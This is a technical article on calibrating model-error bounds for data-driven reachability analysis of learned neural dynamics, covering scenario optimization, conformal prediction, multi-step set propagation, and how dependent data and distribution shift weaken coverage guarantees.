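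One of their examples fits a model and bounds its error on the same data. They draw 1,650 points in the plane and find the strip of smallest vertical width that contains all of them, which amounts to fitting a straight line and taking its maximum residual on the fitting data. The three unknowns are the half-width of the strip and the slope and intercept of its middle line. With d = 3, the formula gives at least 99 per cent coverage with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵. If the line were fixed beforehand, 1,146 points would support the same claim, so fitting the line on the same data requires about 500 more points. The formula requires a convex problem, so it does not apply to fitting a neural network.

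O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, connected conformal prediction and scenario optimization for average violation. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, extended the connection to guarantees that hold with a stated confidence. They show that a conformal threshold gives the same set as a scenario problem with one unknown that keeps the same number of samples.

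**Binomial tail inversion.** The engineer fixes a bound b before looking at the validation set, perhaps from training errors or a design requirement, and counts the residuals above it. If a new residual exceeds b with probability p, the chance of counting k or fewer among n is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

The method finds the largest p at which a count this low still has probability at least β. For a count of zero, this p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = β, so it is again 1 − β^(1/n), which is at most ln(1/β)/n.

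This recipe does not strictly apply to the maximum residual w. No validation residual can exceed w, whatever w's exceedance probability, so counting zero exceedances of w is not evidence. An engineer who takes w from 1,000 tests and reports "no violations in 1,000 tests" still gets the right figure, but only because the derivation above applies the count to the fixed level q. The figure can be badly wrong for any other bound tuned on the test data, such as a box with several adjustable sides.

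### Testing a whole reachable set on held-out data

The same count works for objects more complicated than a residual. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) applied it to reachable sets learned directly from simulated end states, without a dynamics model. They simulated 3,000 random runs, fitted the smallest set from a chosen family around the end states of N runs, and counted how many of the remaining M end states fell outside it. They set β = 10⁻⁹.

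The comparison was with *wait-and-judge*, a scenario method that fits the set to all 3,000 runs. It then removes each run in turn and refits to count how many runs the set depends on. The fewer it depends on, the smaller the bound on the violation probability.

Both methods were tested on the Duffing oscillator, a driven oscillator whose motion can be chaotic, and on a quadrotor model with six state variables. The last two columns of the table below give the upper bound on the probability that a new run ends outside the set.

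| Runs used to fit | Runs used to test | Duffing oscillator | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 0.089 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 0.214 | 0.187 |
| 2,990 | 10 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| 3,000 (wait-and-judge) | none | 0.035 | 0.051 |

At the top of the table, the set is poor because ten runs are too few to find where the others go. At the bottom, the set is probably good, but ten tests are too few to confirm it. Even a perfect set would get the figure 0.874, because 1 − (10⁻⁹)^(1/10) is the best that ten tests can support at this confidence.

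In intermediate cases, the holdout method gives a bound roughly half that of wait-and-judge, with sets of nearly the same size. It took 10 to 15 seconds for the Duffing oscillator, compared with about 22 minutes for wait-and-judge, and under a minute for the quadrotor, compared with about 5.5 hours.

The figure 0.018 comes from finding two of 1,500 end states outside the set. With none outside, it would have been 0.014, and with two outside but 95 per cent confidence, it would have been 0.0042. The difference in confidence accounts for most of the gap between this 1.8 per cent and the 0.3 per cent of the running example.

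The count can also cover an entire trajectory. For a simple linear system, Dietrich and colleagues counted a run as a violation if it left the estimated sets at any time step. They found 138 violations in 1,500 tests, or 9.2 per cent, so the sets were plainly too small. The test still gave an upper bound of 14.4 per cent on the probability of a violation.

### Using a lower order statistic

A single outlier residual can inflate every reachable set computed from w. An engineer can use a smaller order statistic as the bound and report its lower coverage, rather than delete the outlier.

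Suppose that the bound is the residual with exactly k larger ones in the validation set. Its exceedance probability is above ε exactly when at most k residuals exceed q, which happens with probability

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

Statisticians have long tabulated these sample sizes. Kirkpatrick, for example, published tables for upper limits set at the mth-largest value. In the table below, the middle column gives the n needed for 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, and the last two columns apply to n = 1,000.

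| Residual used as the bound | n for 95% coverage | Average exceedance, n = 1,000 | Exceedance at 95% confidence, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Second largest | 93 | 0.2% | 0.47% |
| Third largest | 124 | 0.3% | 0.63% |
| Fifth largest | 181 | 0.5% | 0.91% |
| Tenth largest | 311 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The engineer can also set the required coverage and confidence first, then choose which residual to use as the bound. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* uses the smallest residual that meets both requirements. For 1,000 residuals and a target of 99 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, that is the fifth largest. With fewer than 59 residuals, even the largest is not enough for 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence.

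*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) uses a penalty to make a similar trade-off. Its optimisation program lets some samples fall outside the set but penalises each by ρ times its distance outside. Applied to one bound w on scalar residuals rᵢ, the program minimises w + ρ Σ max(rᵢ − w, 0). Lowering w slightly reduces the first term by that amount and increases the penalty by ρ times that amount for every residual above the bound, so the optimum leaves fewer than 1/ρ residuals outside. Any ρ above 1 gives the maximum, and a ρ between 1/3 and 1/2 gives the third largest residual.

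An engineer can discard more residuals when coverage only has to meet its target on average over possible samples than when it must do so with high confidence for the sample drawn. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak resized an ellipsoid for the Duffing oscillator using 1,047 fresh samples. Their conformal procedure aimed for 95 per cent coverage on average. It set the threshold at the 52nd-largest score, discarding the 51 above it, and reduced the volume by 3.2. Their scenario procedure required 95 per cent coverage with at most a β = 10⁻⁹ probability of falling short. It discarded six samples and reduced the volume by 0.2.

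Some researchers conclude that conformal prediction needs more data to guarantee, with a given confidence, that a bound covers a given share of future errors. But most of the difference in data comes from comparing two different targets. Conformal prediction's usual guarantee is weaker because it only concerns coverage averaged over calibration sets. Vovk's result lets a user choose the rank of the calibration error for the stricter target from the start.

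The engineer has to choose the rank before looking at the residuals. In the running example, w = 0.02 puts the upper end of the first reachable set at 1.01, above the limit of 1.0. If the second-largest residual is 0.008, using it as the bound lowers the upper end to 0.998, and the system passes. An engineer who switches to the second rank for that reason cannot quote 0.47 per cent, because the residuals influenced the choice of rank.

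Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak correct this with a *union bound*, dividing β equally among all the ranks the engineer might have chosen. In their experiment with 1,500 test samples, this raised the average bound on the violation probability from 0.0226, for a plain held-out count, to 0.0280. In the running example, it raises the bound from 0.47 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

The engineer can avoid the penalty for choosing a bound from the validation residuals by fixing the bound before looking at them. The largest bound that meets the requirement is 0.01, since 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.0. One residual exceeds 0.01, so binomial tail inversion gives an exceedance probability of at most 0.47 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The reachable sets are slightly wider than they would be with 0.008, but the claim is valid and the system still passes.

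### The cost of several maxima

When an engineer takes a separate maximum for each component of the error, a new transition breaks the bound if any component exceeds its maximum. A box centred on zero for a six-component state has six unknown half-widths, so Campi and Garatti's formula applies with d = 6. For 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, it requires 208 transitions, compared with 59 for a single scaled norm.

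The box can need more transitions than a single norm because it can have up to six support constraints, which are transitions that each set one side of the box and whose removal would shrink it. If the components rise and fall together, one transition may set all six maxima, and the box then does as well as a single norm. The engineer usually does not know how the components depend on each other, but 208 transitions are enough whatever the dependence. Treating the components separately would require 573, because the 5 per cent exceedance and the 5 per cent risk of a false claim would each be split equally among six maxima.

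An engineer who builds the six-sided box from 59 transitions can claim only that at most 17 per cent of new transitions fall outside it. The next table extends the comparison to other shapes for a six-component error.

| Disturbance bound | Numbers taken from the validation set | n for 95% coverage, 95% confidence | Exceedance at 95% confidence, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scaled norm | 1 | 59 | 0.30% |
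| Box centred on zero | 6 | 208 | 1.0% |
| Box from smallest to largest error | 12 | 361 | 1.8% |
| Smallest ellipsoid | 27 | about 720 | 3.6% |

The tighter shapes need more data, which the comparison of areas for the five example errors left out. The smallest parallelogram with sides along given directions takes four numbers from the data, two for its centre and two for its lengths, and needs 153 transitions for the 95/95 claim. Fitting the shape to the training errors and taking only one scale factor from the validation set keeps most of the tightness and needs 59 validation transitions.

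Dividing the domain into cells also weakens the guarantee. With one maximum in each of 27 cells and 1,000 transitions in total, the formula with d = 27 gives an exceedance probability of at most 3.6 per cent over the whole domain, at 95 per cent confidence. Within a single cell with 37 transitions, the limit is 7.8 per cent. The smaller disturbance bounds in the easy cells may justify these higher limits, but an engineer who quotes the 0.3 per cent for a single maximum alongside them would understate the limit on the exceedance probability by a factor of at least ten.

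A bound on whole trajectories can involve more maxima than there are held-out runs. NeuralPARC's model car manoeuvre lasts 4.9 seconds, divided into intervals of 0.1 seconds. There is one maximum for each of two position coordinates in every interval and one for each of three coordinates of the final state, which makes 101. With 60 runs the formula gives no coverage guarantee, because every run could set at least one maximum.

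*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* reduces each trajectory to one score. It divides the error in each component at each time step by the standard deviation of that error over the training trajectories, and takes the largest result. A single threshold on that score bounds every component at every step. For 95 per cent coverage of whole trajectories with 95 per cent confidence, 59 held-out trajectories are enough, however long they are.

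## Adding the bound to the reachable set over many steps

The maximum residual's 0.3 per cent exceedance figure describes a single prediction, but a safety check usually has to cover tens or hundreds of steps. Reachability software gets there by repeating a short calculation. Starting from the set S₀ of possible starting states, it does the following at each step t:

1. Compute a set P that contains the prediction f̂(x, π(x)) for every state x in Sₜ.
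2. Add the disturbance set to get the next set, Sₜ₊₁ = P ⊕ W.
3. Check that Sₜ₊₁ stays inside the domain where the engineer collected residuals, and that it misses the states to avoid.

The second step is much older than learned models. For a linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bv with v in a bounded set V, *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) gives the states reachable in one step from a set P as AP ⊕ BV. It also uses a Minkowski sum to add an "error ball" that accounts for motion between time steps. The radius of that ball comes from the known equations of motion, whereas the radius of W comes from recordings.

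### Propagating a set through a network

The first step is hard because a neural network is nonlinear. Many networks alternate weighted sums with the *ReLU* function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The simplest sound method tracks only the smallest and largest values each neuron can take. This loses a lot of precision because it ignores that all neurons respond to the same state.

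Suppose the learned model of the running example, x⁺ = 0.9x, is a network with two hidden neurons, ReLU(1.9x) and ReLU(x), whose output is the first minus the second. On the starting interval [0.9, 1.1], the neurons range over [1.71, 2.09] and [0.9, 1.1]. Subtracting these ranges gives [0.61, 1.19], which is sound but more than three times as wide as the exact answer, [0.81, 0.99].

*Linear bound propagation* avoids this by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the network's input rather than two numbers. In the example, it keeps 1.9x and x as expressions and subtracts them to get exactly 0.9x. It loses accuracy only where a neuron's input can have either sign. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 0.5z + 0.5, and the gap between those lines adds slack to the reachable set.

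*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used verifier of this kind. The verifier takes the controller and the learned model as one function and returns a box guaranteed to contain the next state. Feeding each box back in as the next input gives the reachable sets over many steps. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the input box and bound the pieces separately, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor.

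*Star sets* generalise zonotopes by allowing any list of linear inequalities on the coefficients, instead of requiring each coefficient to lie between −1 and 1. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) uses star sets to compute the reachable sets of a ReLU network, either exactly or approximately. The exact version is slow because it has to split a star in two whenever a neuron's input can have either sign. The approximate version is faster but gives looser sets.

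The description of the reachable set grows with each step. If the state has two components and the disturbance set W is a rectangle, each Minkowski sum adds two generators to the zonotope, or 200 after 100 steps. Software usually merges generators to keep the list short, which makes the computed set larger than necessary.

The other problem is that the software may enclose each result in a box before the next step. For example, if a model only rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, the true set never changes size, but a rotated square needs a box 1.41 times as wide. After ten rounds of rotating and boxing, the computed set is 32 times as wide as the true set.

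Cheng, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Tracking Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models under Input Perturbations*, reduce this loss by substituting each step's linear bounds into the next, so that the bounds on a later state depend directly on the starting state and all the inputs since. Shen and Chou compared bounds linked across all the steps with those from their tool, DiffReach, which bounds one step at a time. Over ten steps, the linked bounds gave slightly tighter sets, but DiffReach ran about 100 times faster. Cutting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the volume of DiffReach's sets from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised its running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

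### The example after ten steps

The running example has a linear model, so the set P is exact at every step and all the widening comes from W. Without a disturbance, ten steps multiply the starting interval [0.9, 1.1] by 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.349), giving [0.31, 0.38]. With w = 0.02, each step multiplies both ends by 0.9, then moves each end outward by 0.02. After ten steps the interval is [0.18, 0.51], nearly five times as wide as without the disturbance.

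The inflation on each side is 0.13, the sum of one contribution from each of the ten steps. The error at the tenth step contributes the full 0.02. The error at the ninth is multiplied by 0.9 once and contributes 0.018, and the error at the first is multiplied by 0.9 nine times and contributes 0.0077.

*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same decomposition for neural dynamics with many state components. Its reachable set is a Minkowski sum of the disturbance sets of all earlier steps, each multiplied by a matrix that describes how the closed loop carries a disturbance forward. Those sets cover the error from linearizing the network, plus a disturbance whose size the user supplies. They cover the difference between the network and the real machine only if the user includes it.

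### How fast the inflation grows

A single number captures most of this behaviour. Let ρ be the radius of the set, which for an interval is half its width, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop model, so that two states a distance D apart have predictions at most LD apart. Then each step turns ρ into at most

ρ⁺ = Lρ + w

and after t steps the radius is at most

Lᵗρ₀ + w(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

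The example system has L = 0.9 and ρ₀ = 0.1. The next table compares it with two other systems that have the same initial set and the same w of 0.02.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 35 |

If L is below 1, the radius settles at w/(1 − L), which is 0.2 here, and never exceeds it. If L is above 1, the radius grows exponentially, so halving w would extend the useful horizon by only a few steps, even though about two thirds of the 35 in the last row comes from w and the rest from the starting set.

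For a real network, the recursion is cruder than set propagation because it uses one worst-case L for every state and direction. It is still a quick way to check whether a horizon is feasible before running reachability software.

The relevant L is that of the closed loop. A machine whose model is x⁺ = 1.1x + u has L = 1.1 if the engineer fixes the inputs in advance. With the controller u = −0.2x, it has L = 0.9, because the controller corrects part of each deviation at the next step. Cheng and colleagues prove that for their neural network models a feedback rule exists that keeps the reachable sets from growing without limit. Their disturbance is an assumed perturbation of the control input, so it covers only errors that a wrong input could have produced.

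Li and colleagues give a condition under which the reachable sets stay bounded forever. It uses a function V that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If V shrinks by at least a fraction κ at every step, apart from an increase of at most ν due to the disturbance, then a system that starts where V is at most ν/κ never leaves that region. In the example, V is the size of x, κ is 0.1 and ν is 0.02, so the region is [−0.2, 0.2], which matches the limit of the recursion. The verifier can check the condition on V for a neural network, but it cannot check that the real disturbance stays below 0.02.

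### What an understated bound costs

Propagating sets through the network is sound, so it adds no probability of error. The disturbance set W is based on a sample, so its guarantee is statistical. A proof about the real machine depends on both the propagation and W, so it is only as strong as the claim that w stays in W. More accurate propagation makes the sets smaller but cannot raise the probability that they contain the machine's state.

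Suppose the real machine's state lands 0.03 above the prediction at every step, although the bound assumes an error of at most 0.02. This could happen if the machine now carries a load that it did not carry during the recordings. From a start at 1.1, the state after ten steps is 0.58, while the upper end of the computed set is 0.51. If the state were required to be below 0.55 by then, the engineer would have a proof that the machine meets the requirement even though it does not.

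Even a state that starts at 1.0, the middle of the starting set, leaves the computed sets at the seventh step. By then, the 0.01 missing from w has accumulated to more than 0.05, which exceeds the margin the state had from starting in the middle.

Slack in the propagation can hide such an error. If the software had used the interval ranges from the two-neuron network, its first set would have reached 1.21, and the real machine would have stayed well inside it. An engineer can't rely on this protection, because the amount of slack depends on the network's weights, not the size of the missing error. A tool with tighter propagation would also remove the slack.

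### From one step to a whole horizon

Each step gives the machine a new chance to produce an error larger than w. For T steps, the union bound adds up the one-step exceedance probabilities and gives

P(at least one error above w in T steps) ≤ Tε

With ε = 0.3 per cent and T = 100 steps, the union bound Tε on the probability of at least one exceedance is 30 per cent. If exceedances at different steps were independent, the probability would be 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, or 26 per cent. At ten steps both figures are about 3 per cent. At 1,000 steps the union bound exceeds 100 per cent, and the figure for independent steps is 95 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence attached to ε also applies to the bound over all T steps, because the same w, taken from one validation set, is used at every step.

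Both calculations require the state and input at each step to follow the same distribution as the validation data. A closed loop can easily break this condition by visiting some states more often than the data did. The condition can be relaxed for the union bound, which only adds the T probabilities, so they may differ as long as their average is at most ε. An engineer can meet this weaker condition by recording n separate runs of the closed loop and taking one transition, at a random step, from each. The figure then applies to later runs that start and operate in the same way.

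The figure for independent steps also requires errors to be independent from one step to the next, which real errors seldom are. Consecutive states are usually close together, so a model that is wrong at one step is probably wrong at the next, and exceedances come in clusters. For a given ε, clustering makes a run without any exceedance more likely, but a run with one exceedance probably has several.

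For the union bound over 100 steps to be 5 per cent, ε, the probability of exceeding the error bound at each step, must be 0.05 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 5,990 validation transitions, compared with 59 to show ε = 5 per cent for a single step.

The 30 per cent is a bound on the probability that some error exceeds w, but an error can exceed w without the state leaving its set. An error of 0.03 pushes the state out of the next set only if the prediction lies within 0.01 of the edge of P and the error points outwards. At the tenth step of the example P is 0.29 wide, so most predictions are not that close to the edge. A state that leaves can also return. From 1.1, a first error of 0.03 takes the state to 1.02, just outside the set, which ends at 1.01. If the next error is 0.01, the state moves to 0.928, back inside the set, which now ends at 0.929.

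Persistent errors are more dangerous than random ones because they add up in the same direction. Ten independent random errors, spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02, partly cancel, and their combined effect at the tenth step has a standard deviation of about 0.025. The analysis allows for 0.13, more than five times as much, so random noise can occasionally exceed w without pushing the state outside the reachable set. A persistent error of size w uses the whole allowance, and a larger one eventually exceeds it. Wind gusts are closer to the random case. The model's own error is often closer to the persistent case, because it is a fixed function of the state and input and repeats for as long as the machine stays in a region where the model is wrong.

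The horizon figure also limits what an engineer can conclude from a bounded set such as [−0.2, 0.2], because the proof that the state never leaves the set assumes that no error ever exceeds w. If errors exceed w independently on 0.3 per cent of steps, the first does so after about 333 steps on average, or just over half a minute for a machine that takes ten steps a second.

### One score for each trajectory

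An engineer can remove the factor T by calibrating one score per trajectory, as in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*. There, the 95/95 claim needs 59 held-out trajectories regardless of the horizon. The score already includes accumulated error because the fitted model runs over the whole horizon from each recorded starting state.

The saving in recorded data is small, since 59 runs of 100 steps contain 5,900 transitions. The gain is that errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. If the sensors are noisy and the engineer knows only how often the noise at a single step exceeds some level, the engineer again has to include a factor for the number of steps when bounding the noise, but not when bounding the model's errors.

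The sets are also smaller than with one-step residuals. The software propagates the predictions without any disturbance and adds one set of accumulated errors at each step, so errors that cancelled in the recordings also cancel in the bound. On a linear system with five state variables, a horizon of five steps and random noise, switching to one-step residuals made the last set 11 times larger in volume, equivalent to about 1.6 times the width in each dimension. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) had earlier used a single score for a whole trajectory, with a neural network in place of the least-squares model, and also widened the network's reachable sets by a zonotope.

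In the same experiments, about 2 per cent of the 10,000 test trajectories had a score above the threshold, but nearly all of those still stayed inside the reachable sets at every step. The errors in this system were mostly random noise, so the result is less reassuring for a model with a persistent bias.

The experiments also tested the sets after a change of controller. In the hardest case, runs started at the corners of the starting set and used constant inputs at the limit of their range. The score stayed below the threshold in 97.9 per cent of runs. The coverage of an alternative method, which calibrated the distance of each state from the predicted sets, fell from 98.2 to 66.7 per cent. The prediction error hardly changed because the linear model was nearly correct everywhere, and the remaining error was noise that did not depend on the controller. A neural network that is accurate only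 near its training data would give less protection, because its errors would change with the states that the new controller visits.

### How DiffReach sets its disturbance bound

DiffReach, a tool for neural dynamics that Shen and Chou presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, includes model error in its uncertainty about the starting state. The user supplies a radius, and the tool treats every state within that radius of the estimated starting state as a possible start. This box is meant to represent sensing errors, modelling errors and outside disturbances together. The tool takes no bound from held-out residuals, and its algorithm for discrete-time models passes the set through the network at each step without adding anything to it.

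Shen and Chou used fixed radii in their experiments. For a robot pushing a T-shaped block, they used perturbations of 0.05 when planning and 0.015 in the low-level controller. For a quadrotor, they used 0.3 and 0.1. These values define how strongly they disturbed the system in each test, and they did not get them by measuring how far the learned model was from the machine.

Enlarging the initial set is a poor substitute for adding the error bound at every step. In the running example, the uncertainty about the start shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step, so an initial radius of 0.1 leaves only [0.31, 0.38] after ten steps, the same set as without inflation. To cover [0.18, 0.51] at the tenth step, the user would have to start with a radius of 0.47, which would make the first few sets far too wide to be useful.

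The calibrated error bound w that Shen and Chou suggest would be simple to add. DiffReach represents each set as a linear function plus an interval of leftover error, so adding [−w, w] to that interval after each step would compute the Minkowski sum exactly. The coverage of the resulting sets would depend on how the user obtained w.

The tool's training method affects the other term of the recursion by penalising a network for large reachable sets, which in effect lowers L. Shen and Chou report much tighter sets and a slight loss of prediction accuracy. A less accurate network will usually have a larger w, so an engineer who adds the error bound should compare the final sets of networks trained with and without the penalty, not just their growth rates.

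Frequent replanning limits how much model error builds up during operation. On a real robot arm, DiffReach replanned from the current state about ten times a second, so any error that the sets left out could accumulate only over the few steps between plans. Shen and Chou describe this hardware test as qualitative and don't report how often the block's position left the predicted sets.

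## Checking the assumptions behind the coverage figure

The 0.3 per cent figure for 1,000 validation transitions comes from a calculation that treats them as independent draws from one distribution. The figure is not valid if the engineer used the validation data to choose the model, if the residuals depend on each other, or if the machine later operates in states that the recordings seldom visited. An engineer cannot detect any of these problems from the value of w, so each needs its own check.

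### Choosing the model with the validation data

Suppose an engineer trains 20 networks, computes the maximum residual of each on the same 1,000 transitions, and keeps the network with the smallest. For any one network fixed in advance, the chance that its maximum has an exceedance probability above ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 20 is therefore at most

20(1 − ε)ⁿ

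Setting this to 0.05 gives ε = 0.6 per cent for n = 1,000, twice the figure for a single network. ε rises slowly with the number of candidates, and 1,000 networks would give 1.0 per cent.

This correction requires the engineer to fix the list of candidate networks before seeing any validation residuals. Engineers often look at the largest residual, collect more training data near it, retrain, and measure again on the same validation set. Each new network then depends on the earlier results, so the number of networks the engineer could have ended up with is unknown.

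Conformal prediction can also lose its coverage guarantee when the calibration data are used to choose the model. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) explains that the choice depends on the calibration points but not on the new point, so the new point is no longer interchangeable with them. Its method restores the average coverage guarantee by including the new point in the selection. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) recalibrates after the choice using the ranks of the scores, but its guarantee requires a selection rule that does not depend on the calibration data. Neither method helps if the network has already been tuned on its validation residuals.

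Comparing w with the residuals from a fresh set of the same size shows whether reusing the held-out set has made w too small. If the held-out set was not reused, the largest of the 2,000 residuals in the two sets combined is equally likely to be in either, so at least one fresh residual exceeds w half the time. The chance that five or more exceed it is about 3 per cent, and the chance that ten or more do is about 0.1 per cent.

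The fresh set also solves the problem, because the 0.3 per cent bound holds for the largest error on that set. An engineer who cannot record more data can use 500 of the 1,000 transitions to choose the network and the other 500 to compute w. The bound is then 0.6 per cent, the same as with the correction for 20 candidates, but it does not depend on how many networks the engineer tried on the first 500.

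### Residuals that depend on each other

Errors tend to cluster within a flight, so 1,000 residuals from 20 flights of 50 steps each may carry little more information than 20 independent samples.

In the extreme case, each flight counts as one sample, represented by its largest residual. The largest of these 20 numbers is the same w as before, but with n = 20 the formula gives a probability of at most 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, that the largest error in a new flight exceeds w. This requires the flights to be independent, and twenty flights made on one windy afternoon may not be.

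For a claim about a whole flight, counting flights instead of individual errors weakens the guarantee only slightly, because adding up the one-step figure of 0.3 per cent over 50 steps already gives 15 per cent. Dependence between errors mainly weakens the one-step claim, because the engineer can no longer say that only 0.3 per cent of individual errors exceed w.

To see whether errors cluster, the engineer can take the flight that produced w and count how many of its 50 residuals are larger than every residual in the other 19 flights. If the residuals were independent, the count would be one about 95 per cent of the time and three or more about one time in 400. A count of 30 would mean the whole flight was unusual. A plot of the residuals in time order shows the same thing less precisely.

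Dependence also makes the validation residuals too small if the engineer shuffles all the transitions and holds out a random tenth. The state hardly changes from one step to the next, so the validation set then contains near-copies of training transitions. Holding out whole flights avoids this.

Studies of how much coverage conformal prediction loses on dependent data assume that distant points in a recording are nearly independent. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) showed that the usual guarantees then hold approximately. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) gave a sharper result. In its motivating experiment, each error was the sum of t + 1 consecutive random numbers, so errors more than t steps apart were independent. With a 90 per cent target and a million trials averaged for each setting, coverage was exact for independent errors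 and otherwise fell short by an amount that seemed proportional to t/n. Barber and Pananjady then proved a bound on the loss that explains this pattern.

That result is much more reassuring for a 90 per cent interval than for a maximum. With t = 10 and n = 1,000, the ratio t/n is 1 per cent. A coverage loss of that order is small beside a target exceedance of 10 per cent, but it is ten times the 0.1 per cent average exceedance of the maximum of 1,000 independent residuals. The loss on a particular machine may be smaller than the bound allows, but the engineer would have to show that. The result also concerns the next point in the same recording, averaged over possible recordings, whereas a safety check usually concerns a new run.

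*Thinning* means keeping one residual in every K, so that the remaining residuals are nearly independent. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) analyses thinning for Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the current one. Its bounds depend on the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on the current one. For a mixing time of 10 steps and n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the bound on lost coverage is 26 per cent without thinning and 0.14 per cent with the best K.

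Their rule for choosing K is

K = ln(n) / ln(1/ρ)

where ρ is the factor by which dependence shrinks at each step. For data on exchange rates, they estimated ρ from how quickly the correlation between returns fell as the gap between them grew. If ρ is 0.9 and n is 1,000, K is about 66 and only 15 residuals remain. At 95 per cent confidence, 15 independent residuals support an exceedance probability of at most 18 per cent.

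The engineer can keep the other 985 residuals and change only the sample size in the formula. The maximum of the full set, w, is at least as large as the maximum of the 15, so any upper bound on the probability of exceeding the smaller maximum also holds for w.

In Zheng and Proutiere's experiments on two simulated processes and on exchange rates and electricity prices, all the methods came close to their target coverage when n was large, including the one without thinning. This result, like Barber and Pananjady's, suggests that dependence reduces coverage only slightly when the target is moderate. Thinning also relies on the process settling into a steady pattern. A 50-step flight that takes off, manoeuvres and lands never does, so using only the largest error from each flight is safer.

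### Operation that differs from the recordings

A controller pushes the machine towards some states and away from others, so the transitions in operation may not follow the distribution of the validation data.

Let p(x, u) be the density of states and inputs in the validation data and q(x, u) the density in operation. Let h(x, u) be the probability that an error exceeds w at a given state and input. If q is at most Λ times p everywhere, then

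exceedance in operation = ∫ h q ≤ Λ ∫ h p = Λε

With Λ = 50, the 0.3 per cent in the running example becomes 15 per cent. The proof requires h to be the same in both settings, so it covers changes in where the machine goes but not changes to the machine itself, such as a worn tyre or a heavier load.

Λ can easily reach 50. Suppose the engineer spread the validation transitions evenly over the example's domain, from 0 to 1.2, and the controller keeps the state within a band 0.024 wide. The state is then in that band 50 times as often as in the validation data. Only about 20 of the 1,000 transitions lie in the band, and those 20 residuals alone would support a bound of 14 per cent, so the two calculations agree closely. With six state variables, a controller that keeps each one in half of its range already gives Λ = 64.

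If operation includes states that the recordings never visited, Λ is infinite and the validation data support no claim about those states. To check for this, the engineer can split the domain into cells and divide each cell's share of closed-loop visits by its share of validation transitions. The largest ratio is a rough estimate of Λ, but it can be too low because the visits may cluster within a cell.

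The best remedy is to record the validation data under the final controller, which makes Λ equal to 1. Drawing each validation transition with equal probability from closed-loop runs or uniform sampling also works. Each state then appears in the data at least half as often as it does under the controller, so Λ is at most 2 and the bound is 0.6 per cent. The uniform samples provide some data from the rest of the domain in case the controller changes.

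### Published guarantees under a shift

*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* addresses the case where the calibration runs come from a simulator that differs from the deployed system. Its method trains the neural network to minimise a high quantile of the largest scaled error in each trajectory, instead of the average squared error. It then uses fresh simulated trajectories to bound that error, allowing for a distribution shift of size τ.

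The shift is measured in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A residual above the bound is one such event, so its probability in operation is at most ε + τ. To compensate, the method picks a higher-ranked residual as its bound. *PCA-DDReach*, the 2025 follow-up, gives the rank for coverage δ from L calibration residuals as

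(L + 1)(1 + 1/L)(δ + τ), rounded up

The rank cannot exceed L, so with L = 1,000 and τ = 0.15, even the largest held-out error guarantees at most 84.8 per cent coverage on average. More data would raise this figure only towards 85 per cent. Under the Λε bound, by contrast, ten times the data still reduces the exceedance to about a tenth.

The 2024 experiments simulated a shift by increasing the noise in the system after calibration. Each experiment used 10,000 calibration trajectories, and the table gives the share of 300,000 trajectories from the shifted system whose error stayed below the bound.

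| System | Increase in noise variance | Allowed τ | Target | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, 12 state variables | 1.8 times | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, 12 state variables | 2.2 times | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time | 1.9 times | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the correction, coverage missed the target in every case, although the standard deviation of the noise had grown by less than half. This was not always visible in the reachable sets. For the quadcopter, they contained all 10,000 test trajectories with or without the correction, because the software propagated them approximately and made them much larger than necessary. For the oscillator, the software used exact propagation, and the uncorrected sets contained only 56.5 per cent of the trajectories.

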